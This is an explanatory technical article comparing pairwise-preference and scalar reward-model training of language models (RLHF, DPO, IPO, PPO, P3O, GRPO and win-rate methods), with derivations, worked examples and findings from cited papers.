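# Training language models on pairwise wins and losses or on a scalar reward model: sample efficiency, noise and the Bradley-Terry assumption

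## What are the two ways of learning from comparisons?

Preference training uses judgements about the quality of a language model's answers to steer what it learns. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, and only then train it on judgements, most often of the form "answer A is better than answer B". The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one of several components in current practice. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and supply the training signal. Developers use judgements where no such check exists, as with tone, clarity or helpfulness.

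Developers can train a language model on comparisons either through a reward model or directly. In the first method, they use the comparisons to fit a second model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In the second, they update the language model on the comparisons themselves. Both methods can start from the same data, so the common description of the choice as "pairwise" versus "absolute" feedback is misleading.

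### Policies and preference data

The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response *y*. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training makes some responses more probable and others less. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the version fine-tuned on written examples. This copy is called the reference policy, π_ref, and developers use it to measure how far the policy has moved.

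Each entry in a preference dataset is a triple of a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added a warning to check more recent sources, and won. The triple records which answer won but not the reason, which could have been the right name, the warning or just the greater length.

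People collect verdicts like this, instead of more examples of good answers, mostly because choosing is easier than writing. As Liu and colleagues point out, good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct response for an expert to write down. According to Lambert, the language models that now often stand in for human judges are also better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at producing a good one.

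Comparisons are a weaker kind of label because the winner only has to be better than the alternative, so both responses in a pair may be wrong. The labels are also opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a false answer for sounding confident.

### From wins to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison yields a winner and no amount. Getting numbers out of it takes an assumption about how quality turns into choices, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives each response a latent score *r* and sets the chance that A beats B to

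$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises this to 95%, and equal scores give each an even chance.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1 and A still wins 73% of the time. No number of comparisons is therefore enough to distinguish the first pair of scores from the second. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and the constant cancels.

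The Bradley-Terry model also treats outcomes as random. In the first example the weaker response wins 27% of the time, so an upset in the data isn't necessarily a labelling mistake. But the model assumes that each response has the same score whatever it is compared with. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) argue in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences violate this assumption, for instance by forming cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

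### The reward-model route

The first stage produces the reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small one that emits a single number for a prompt and a response. They then adjust the network to minimise, on average over the dataset,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the verdict the judge actually returned. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has the two level, the loss is 0.69, and if it puts the loser ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a fair summary: a standard statistical method with a very large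 network inside it.

The size of each correction is proportional to one minus the probability that the reward model gave the observed winner, so more surprising verdicts produce larger corrections. A pair that the model already orders as the judge did, by a margin of 3, gets a weight of about 0.05, and a pair that it orders the opposite way by a margin of 1 gets 0.73. Pairs on which the model disagrees with the judge therefore dominate the training, and the judge will be wrong about some of them.

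According to Lambert, OpenAI's developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that came next. People ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since they share a prompt and the same nine responses. When the developers shuffled such comparisons freely into the dataset, the reward model overfitted, so they kept all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch.

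In the second stage the reward model stands in for the judge. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. If a response is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference, its log ratio is log 4, or about 1.39, and with β set to 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.14 points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

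The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited set of responses. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, so its score goes up while its answers get worse.

Developers mostly use policy-gradient algorithms to maximize this objective. These algorithms sample responses, assign each a number called the advantage, and change the network's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. They differ in how they calculate the advantage and how they limit each update.

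Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in the early systems, trains another large network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is roughly the reward obtained minus the reward predicted. PPO also uses clipping to limit how far each update moves the policy. If the clipping limit is 0.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the response was sampled. Developers have to run four models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function.

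Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It samples a group of *G* responses to the same prompt and judges each against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 10 to every reward or doubling every reward leaves these advantages unchanged, but they do depend on the relative spacing of the rewards. If the best response had scored 4 instead of 6, the order would be the same, but the advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and training would encourage the third response instead of leaving it alone.

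Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages for four responses whose scores differ by hundredths of a point as large as those for four whose scores differ by whole points. It also inflates the updates on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out for this reason.

### The direct route

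Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method that skips the separate reward model. It trains on the existing preference dataset, usually without generating new responses. It treats β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as each response's reward and puts it into the same loss that reward models use. This formula for the reward comes from solving the KL-regularised objective exactly. The implicit reward starts at zero for every response because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, their implicit rewards become about 0.07 and −0.07. The implied chance of the winner winning rises from 50% to a little over 53%, and further training widens the gap between the rewards.

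DPO removes the separate reward model and the sampling loop, but it keeps the assumption that one number per response explains the preference judgments. Raheja and Pochhi describe two approximations in standard RLHF: it turns pairwise preferences into scores, and it relies on a reward model to judge responses that were not in its training data. They say DPO gets rid of only the reward model. Lambert goes further, saying that DPO does learn a reward model and that it confuses people to describe the method as training a policy directly. Both readings are mathematically right, but in practice DPO leaves the developer with a trained policy and no separate model to score new responses.

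### Three separate choices

Arguments about "pairwise" and "absolute" training tend to run together three decisions that a developer can make more or less independently.

Judges can compare two responses, or they can score each response by itself, say from 1 to 5. The two formats don't record the same information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators at the data company Scale AI rate each response for helpfulness, then say which of the two was better and by how much. The answers mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the stated preference. But in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them, a difference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

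Developers can convert ratings into comparisons after collecting them. UltraFeedback, for example, took responses that an AI judge had rated and paired the highest-rated with a lower-rated one. Wang and colleagues found that converted ratings were comparatively poor training data for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Comparisons can also record the strength of a preference, and Wang and colleagues' annotators marked each one as slight, clear or strong.

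A second decision is whether to fit a scalar reward model, which gives each response one number. Developers can train it on ratings, by minimising the squared error between its output and the rating, or on comparisons, by using the Bradley-Terry loss. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on matched data with the same 70-billion-parameter base model. They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The best model fitted to ratings got 93.0%, the plain Bradley-Terry model got 91.5%, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences got 92.7%. These are 2024 figures on a single benchmark, and gaps this small don't settle much, but they make it hard to argue that one format produces a categorically better reward model.

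A model can also learn from comparisons without giving each response a scalar score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, describes two models that its developers trained on the same preference data from the same starting weights. One scores each response separately, while the other reads both responses together and outputs which is better. The developers calculated win rates with both models, partly to guard against a policy that had learned to exploit one of them.

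The last decision is whether the training update uses the sizes of scores or only wins and losses. GRPO on reward-model scores uses sizes, as the change from 6 to 4 showed. Standard DPO takes only the winner of each comparison from the data. Its corrections vary in size, but that variation comes from the policy's own implicit rewards. Reinforcement learning can also use only wins and losses. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that compares every pair of responses in a group and gives GRPO each response's win rate as its reward. A developer could also fit a scalar reward model and use only its ranking of the group, which would count as "absolute" by the second decision and "pairwise" by the third.

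| Method | What judges do | Separate scalar reward model? | What the policy update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to ratings | Score each response | Yes, by squared error | Score sizes |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | Compare two responses | Yes, by the Bradley-Terry loss | Score sizes |
| DPO | Compare two responses | No; the policy encodes an implicit reward | Which response won |
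| Win-rate training | Compare responses within a group | Not needed | Share of comparisons won |

### Most "absolute" reward models come from comparisons

The second row of the table is the usual case in RLHF. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on relative judgements, with ratings more often kept as extra information. A reward model trained this way takes one response and returns one number, so it looks like an absolute measure, and people describe it as one. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, covers models that score generated pictures. It defines its "pointwise" reward models as giving an absolute assessment of quality, suitable for thresholds and filtering, but trains them with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs.

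A reward model trained on comparisons outputs a single number, but its training data doesn't fix where zero lies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only differences between rewards. Suppose a reward model added 10 points to every answer to a chemistry question. Its loss on the comparisons would be the same, but a filter that kept every answer scoring above 5 might let through all the chemistry answers, good and bad. In practice one network scores all the prompts, so the offsets probably aren't that large. But the loss doesn't constrain them, so a developer who wants to use a threshold has to check it against other evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging such a model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its effect on the policy, rather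 than treating its raw score as a utility.

The lack of a fixed zero in the reward scores does little harm when training the policy. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant shared by the responses to one prompt, and PPO's value function can learn to predict that constant and cancel it. This leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt, which are also all that DPO uses. The choice between the two routes therefore depends mainly on whether the estimated *size* of those differences is useful and whether a separate model should estimate it.

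## Where does each method rely on the Bradley-Terry model?

Every method that uses the sizes of score differences depends on the Bradley-Terry model, because those sizes come from the model. DPO also depends on it, and its derivation shows exactly where the assumption enters.

### Reward models

For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry model assumes almost nothing. If A beats B with probability *p*, a score difference equal to the log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), reproduces that probability exactly, provided *p* isn't 0 or 1. The model constrains the probabilities only when there are three or more responses. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A scores 1 point more than B and 2 points more than C, so the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If judges actually choose A over C 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, and the reward model can only approximate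 them.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, examine why the Bradley-Terry model, which was designed for repeated matches between players, works for language-model answers. A longer version, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), derives the model's logistic curve by assuming that each response has a fixed true quality, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's quality and picks the response with the larger total. It also assumes that the difference between the two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair.

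Under these premises, a score difference measures how widely annotators agree, not how much better one response is. If two answers differ only by a typo and 98% of annotators pick the clean one, their scores differ by 3.9. If two very different essays split annotators 60 to 40, their scores differ by only 0.4, even if both groups feel strongly. An update that uses the size of the score difference therefore responds much more strongly to the typo than to the differences between the essays.

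The logistic curve is a choice. With normally distributed biases, the same argument gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If both curves are scaled so that a 1-point lead wins 73% of the time, they nearly agree on how often a 3-point lead wins, at 95% for Bradley-Terry and 97% for Thurstone. At 6 points, Bradley-Terry predicts an upset about once in 400 comparisons and Thurstone about once in 9,000. Telling the two apart would take a great many lopsided comparisons, so the sizes of large score differences depend heavily on which curve the developer picked.

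Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, it determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so scores for different prompts needn't be comparable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by such constants, and proves that equivalent functions lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty.

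### Deriving DPO

DPO works because the policy doesn't need the constant that comparisons can't supply. The derivation starts from the objective of the reward-model route. For one prompt *x*, both of its terms fit inside a single average, which then splits in a different way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

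where

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best possible policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The partition function Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

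Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β be 1. Multiplying each probability by *e* to the power of its reward gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79. Dividing each by 2.79 gives the optimal probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

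$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the example, the three log ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards minus log Z(x), which is 1.03.

Up to this point the algebra holds for any reward function and involves no assumption about judges. Bradley-Terry enters at the next step, which sets the chance of the winner winning to the logistic function of the reward difference. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

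$$P(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset. The partition function cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt, because each prompt has its own partition function.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because every class of equivalent reward functions contains one that equals β times a log ratio. DPO therefore fits the same Bradley-Terry model as the reward-model route, with the policy itself as the scoring network. Where preferences don't follow that model, both routes fit the wrong likelihood. The match between the routes also requires a policy flexible enough to represent π*, which a real network may not be. Some DPO variants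 keep the Bradley-Terry assumption too. Raheja and Pochhi classify SimPO, which has no reference policy, as a Bradley-Terry method because it keeps the logistic loss.

### IPO: win probabilities in place of log-odds

The log-odds of winning are 4.6 for a response that wins 99% of the time, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. Most preference datasets hold a single verdict per pair, so the winner's observed win rate is 100%, and DPO can always lower its loss by raising the winner's probability further relative to the loser's. When a separate reward model is fitted first, it tends to smooth out these extremes before the policy is trained. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss of this smoothing as one reason DPO can drift towards always giving the same answer.

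Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put both routes into one family of objectives. The policy's response *y* faces a response *y′* from a fixed opponent μ, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where Ψ is any function that never decreases and τ plays the part of β. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, Ψ equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents then leaves r(y) minus a constant, which is the usual RLHF objective. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) takes Ψ to be the identity function, so the policy maximises its win rate against μ. This needs no latent scores, only probabilities of winning. The resulting loss on a dataset of comparisons is

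$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

With τ at 0.1, each verdict moves the gap between the two log ratios towards 5 and no further. If judges disagree about a pair, some verdicts move the gap towards 5 and others towards −5, and minimising the squared error moves it to the average of these targets.

An example with only two possible responses, A and B, shows the difference. The opponent produces each with equal probability, and β and τ are both 0.1. If A wins 73% of the time, the DPO optimum multiplies the odds of A against B by about 22,000 relative to the reference policy, and the IPO optimum multiplies them by 10. At 99%, the multipliers are about 10^20 for DPO and 134 for IPO. As the win rate approaches 100%, DPO's multiplier grows without bound, while IPO's rises only to 148. Because β and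 τ scale different quantities, the meaningful comparison is how each multiplier grows with the win rate, not how large it is at a given rate.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed margin can leave the losing response more likely than the winner, because IPO measures the margin from the reference policy. If the reference makes the loser about 3,000 times as likely as the winner, a log gap of 8, a margin of 5 reduces the gap to 3. A policy with zero IPO loss then still makes the loser about 20 times as likely. Long responses can easily differ this much, because their log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens. IPO also constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, so both probabilities can fall together.

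IPO still reduces each response to one number, its win rate against a comparison policy μ. Cyclic preferences don't violate any of the method's assumptions, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes it as allowing non-transitive preferences. But when preferences form a cycle, which response ranks highest depends on the μ the developer chose.

### Per-prompt shifts in PPO, P3O and GRPO

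The free constant cancels out of the DPO loss. In reinforcement learning on reward-model scores, the constant's effect depends on the algorithm. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm invariant if two equivalent reward functions produce identical updates on the same prompts and responses. They prove that DPO and their algorithm, P3O, are invariant and that PPO is not.

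The argument begins with the basic policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. For one prompt it is the sum of r(y)∇π(y) over all responses. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and subtracting the policy's average reward from every r(y) changes nothing. Writing that average as a sum over a second response turns the gradient into

$$\sum_{y_1,\,y_2}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1).$$

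P3O samples two responses per prompt to estimate this sum and adds PPO-style clipping. Any constant that the reward model adds to all of a prompt's scores cancels within each pair.

PPO subtracts the value function's prediction instead. If two one-token responses score 2 and 1 and the value function predicts 1.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 10 to both scores changes the advantages to 10.5 and 9.5. Until the value function learns to predict the higher scores, PPO raises the probability of the worse response almost as strongly as that of the better one.

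The theorem compares only runs that start from the same value function. Once the value function has learned the offset, the advantages match again. The offset also averages out of the unclipped gradient over many samples. It probably makes training noisier early on, and Rafailov and colleagues mention that a common remedy is to normalise the rewards to average zero for each prompt.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarisation and on helpful-and-harmless dialogue, with policies of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, P3O won 57.0% of dialogue comparisons against PPO, and an online version of DPO won only 45.4% against P3O. Online DPO and P3O had almost the same reward-model score (−0.298 and −0.302), but online DPO moved further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 12.0 against 9.8. These are small models from 2023, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect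 of shift invariance. P3O also differs from PPO in updating on whole responses instead of single tokens and in training no value function, and either difference could explain its gain over PPO.

GRPO, which appeared after P3O, avoids the problem in the same way. A response's reward minus the group mean is the same thing as its average lead over the members of the group:

$$r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i-r_j).$$

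GRPO also uses only reward differences, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Any constant added to all the rewards cancels immediately, whereas PPO has to learn it first. With a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.01 points or by 10, so GRPO uses only which response scored higher. With larger groups it also uses the relative spacing of the rewards, which still comes from the Bradley-Terry fit. If the reward model scores the second-best response too close to the best, subtracting the mean doesn't correct the error.

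### Does training need the whole model?

Statisticians usually apply Bradley-Terry where each player has many matches. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses give *N*/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. Reward modelling is possible only because a network predicts scores from features of the text, so what it learns about one response applies to similar ones.

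Sun and colleagues prove that this works in the limit. Their setting is a network that maps an embedding (a list of *d* numbers summarising the prompt and response) to a score, trained on *n* comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, the error in the predicted win probabilities, measured by a capped KL divergence, shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}},$$

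apart from logarithmic factors and the network's depth. Here *s* measures how smooth the reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when near-certain preferences are rarer.

The exponent depends heavily on *d*. With *s* = 2 and α = 1, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons if the embedding has 10 dimensions, and about 2^500 times as many if it has 2,000. The theorem guarantees that the reward model converges, but it doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. It also assumes that Bradley-Terry generated the labels, so it can't be evidence that Bradley-Terry is right.

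The error in the estimated score difference equals the error in the win probability times a factor that grows rapidly as the win probability approaches 0 or 1. In the paper's bound, this factor is about 6 when a pair is evenly matched and about 200 when one response wins 99% of the time. Comparisons between responses of similar quality therefore give the most accurate estimates of score differences.

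But Sun and colleagues doubt that training needs accurate sizes. They propose a weaker goal called order consistency, which only requires the learned reward to put responses in the same order as the true reward. This is enough for best-of-*N* sampling, in which a developer generates *N* responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for the KL-regularised objective. In the three-response example above, changing the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 4 preserves the order but raises the best response's optimal probability from 0.53 to 0.89.

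They also prove that, under demanding conditions, a model that agrees with annotators will mostly agree with the true order. In one case, the model must agree with annotators 99.75% of the time, and the annotators must themselves be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly all pairs. The bound then guarantees the right order for only about 75% of pairs.

One proposed alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two training examples, one response labelled "won" and the other "lost", and the classifier learns to predict the label from one response at a time. Its log-odds of "won" then serve as the reward. Developers can use any standard classifier, including decision trees. However, each example omits the competing response, so a narrow loss to an excellent answer counts the same as a loss to a poor one.

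To compare the two, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 training runs with responses from six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with more errors when the two responses had closer scores. The reward models under test were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings. Each selected the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and the labelling model then scored the selected response without noise.

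With 40,000 comparisons and about 5% to 38% of the labels flipped, Bradley-Terry models did better than classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that rate, the classifiers lost less performance and did better. The classifiers also did better throughout when the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000, but those runs used the third-noisiest of six noise settings, which may have favoured the classifiers.

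The classifiers won under noise even though the Bradley-Terry assumption held. The simulated annotator picked the better response with a probability equal to the logistic function of a multiple of the score difference, which is the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled scores. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the two losses behave with limited data and small networks. The experiments don't test what happens when real preferences violate the model. Best-of-500 selection also depends only on the order of the scores, so Bradley-Terry models gain nothing there from estimating the size of score differences accurately.

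In their last set of experiments, Sun and colleagues had the annotator compare responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs did. Two answers from one language model to the same prompt tend to be close in quality, and annotators mislabel close pairs more often. If quality follows a bell curve and the annotator's precision matches the spread of quality, annotators label only 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Pairing responses across prompts widens the gaps in quality. When same-prompt pairs came from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, training on them often produced no useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. Cross-prompt pairs helped much less when the same-prompt pairs were the best and worst of ten.

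This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' advice not to compare responses across prompts because the per-prompt constant is arbitrary. Their advice applies to data with only same-prompt comparisons, which cannot determine the constants. Cross-prompt comparisons can, if the judge is able to make them. Sun and colleagues' annotator was able to because it was a reward model that scored every answer. Whether people can consistently judge a poem against a proof is a separate question. The corollary's advice to compare close pairs also involves a tradeoff, since pairs with wide gaps give cleaner labels but less exact estimates of the gap's size.

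### What each method assumes

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss | The log-odds of winning equal a difference between two scores | Score differences misstate preferences, and updates that use sizes inherit the error |
| Classifier as reward model | A response that wins more often against the sampled opponents is better | Responses with weak opponents get scores that are too high |
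| PPO on reward-model scores | Score differences are accurate, and the value function has learned each prompt's offset | Wrong sizes distort the update; an unlearned offset adds noise and can reinforce bad responses |
| P3O on reward-model scores | Differences within a prompt are accurate; offsets don't matter | Pairs with exaggerated differences dominate the update |
| GRPO on reward-model scores | Relative spacing within a group is accurate; offsets and overall scale don't matter | Middling responses get too much or too little encouragement |
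| DPO | Bradley-Terry holds, and the policy can represent the optimum | The implicit reward fits the wrong likelihood; near-unanimous preferences push it towards extremes |
| IPO | Win rate against the chosen opponent is the right goal | The preferred response can change when the opponent does |

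## How can wins and losses drive reinforcement learning directly?

GRPO removes the offset and overall scale of a group's rewards but keeps their relative spacing, which comes from the reward model. Developers can remove the spacing too by using only wins and losses. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks the better response in each pair, and each response's advantage depends only on how many others it beat. The rest of the algorithm, including the clipping, stays the same.

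Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, defines the advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* as

$$A_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}c_{ij},$$

where c_ij is 1 if response *i* beats response *j*, −1 if it loses and 0 if they tie. This is the response's win rate within the group, stretched to run from −1 to 1. A response that beats all the others gets 1, and one that beats half of them gets 0.

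Suppose a reward model gives four responses the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0. Their mean is 1.4 and their standard deviation is 2.08.

| Score | GRPO advantage | Win-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.63 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.58 | −1/3 |
| 0.3 | −0.53 | 1/3 |
| 5.0 | 1.73 | 1 |

GRPO gives the three weaker responses almost the same negative advantage. Win-rate training separates them and gives a positive advantage to the third, which beat two of the other three responses. Changing the top score to 0.4 would change GRPO's advantages but not the win-rate advantages.

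### What training gains and loses without score sizes

Which set of advantages is better depends on whether the 5.0 score is accurate. If the reward model overrated an ordinary answer, GRPO learns almost nothing from the group about the other three answers. Win-rate training keeps that information, but it still gives the overrated answer the highest advantage, because using ranks limits the effect of an inflated score without correcting the order.

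If the 5.0 is accurate, win-rate training is at a disadvantage. For example, the fourth response may have solved the problem while the other three failed. Win-rate training then makes one of the failures more likely because it was slightly less bad than the other two.

Near-ties cause a similar problem. Four responses that score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 get the same win-rate advantages as the group in the table. GRPO also magnifies such small gaps, because it divides by the standard deviation. Allowing the judge to declare ties reduces the problem.

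Win-rate advantages don't change if a developer squares positive scores, takes their logarithms or applies any other increasing function to them. GRPO's advantages stay the same only when the function shifts or rescales the scores. The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves therefore affects a rank-based update only if it changes which response scores higher.

Training on wins and losses discards no information when rewards are 0 or 1, as when a program marks mathematics answers right or wrong. The difference between two such rewards is always −1, 0 or 1, which equals c_ij. If three of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets 5/7 and each wrong one gets −3/7, the same as subtracting the group mean from each reward and multiplying by 8/7.

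A developer can also keep the sizes of the reward differences but give less weight to the uncertain ones. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each response an interval of plausible rewards instead of a single score. The advantage is still an average of differences between pairs, but the method multiplies the difference between two midpoints by λ/(h_i + h_j + λ), where h_i and h_j are half the widths of the two intervals and λ sets how strongly width counts. In the paper's example, three responses have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first has by far the widest interval. Ordinary averaging gives the second response an advantage of −0.007. Giving less weight to its loss against the uncertain first response changes this to +0.0025, so training slightly encourages it. On reasoning benchmarks, with few labelled prompts and many unlabelled ones, the method's average accuracy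 exceeded the best rival's by a relative 5.2% on familiar kinds of task and 7.0% on unfamiliar ones.

### What the update optimises

Yu proves that win-rate training follows the win rate against the current policy. The argument is short. Hold one response fixed. The other members of its group are independent samples from the same policy, so the average verdict against them equals, in expectation,

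$$W_\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[c(y,y')\big],$$

which is how often *y* beats the current policy minus how often it loses. Raising each response's probability in proportion to this number moves the policy in the direction that most quickly improves its win rate against a frozen copy of itself.

IPO also maximises a win rate, but against a fixed opponent μ, whereas here the opponent improves along with the policy. A response that beats 90% of the policy's samples early in training may beat only 40% of them later, and training then lowers the response's probability.

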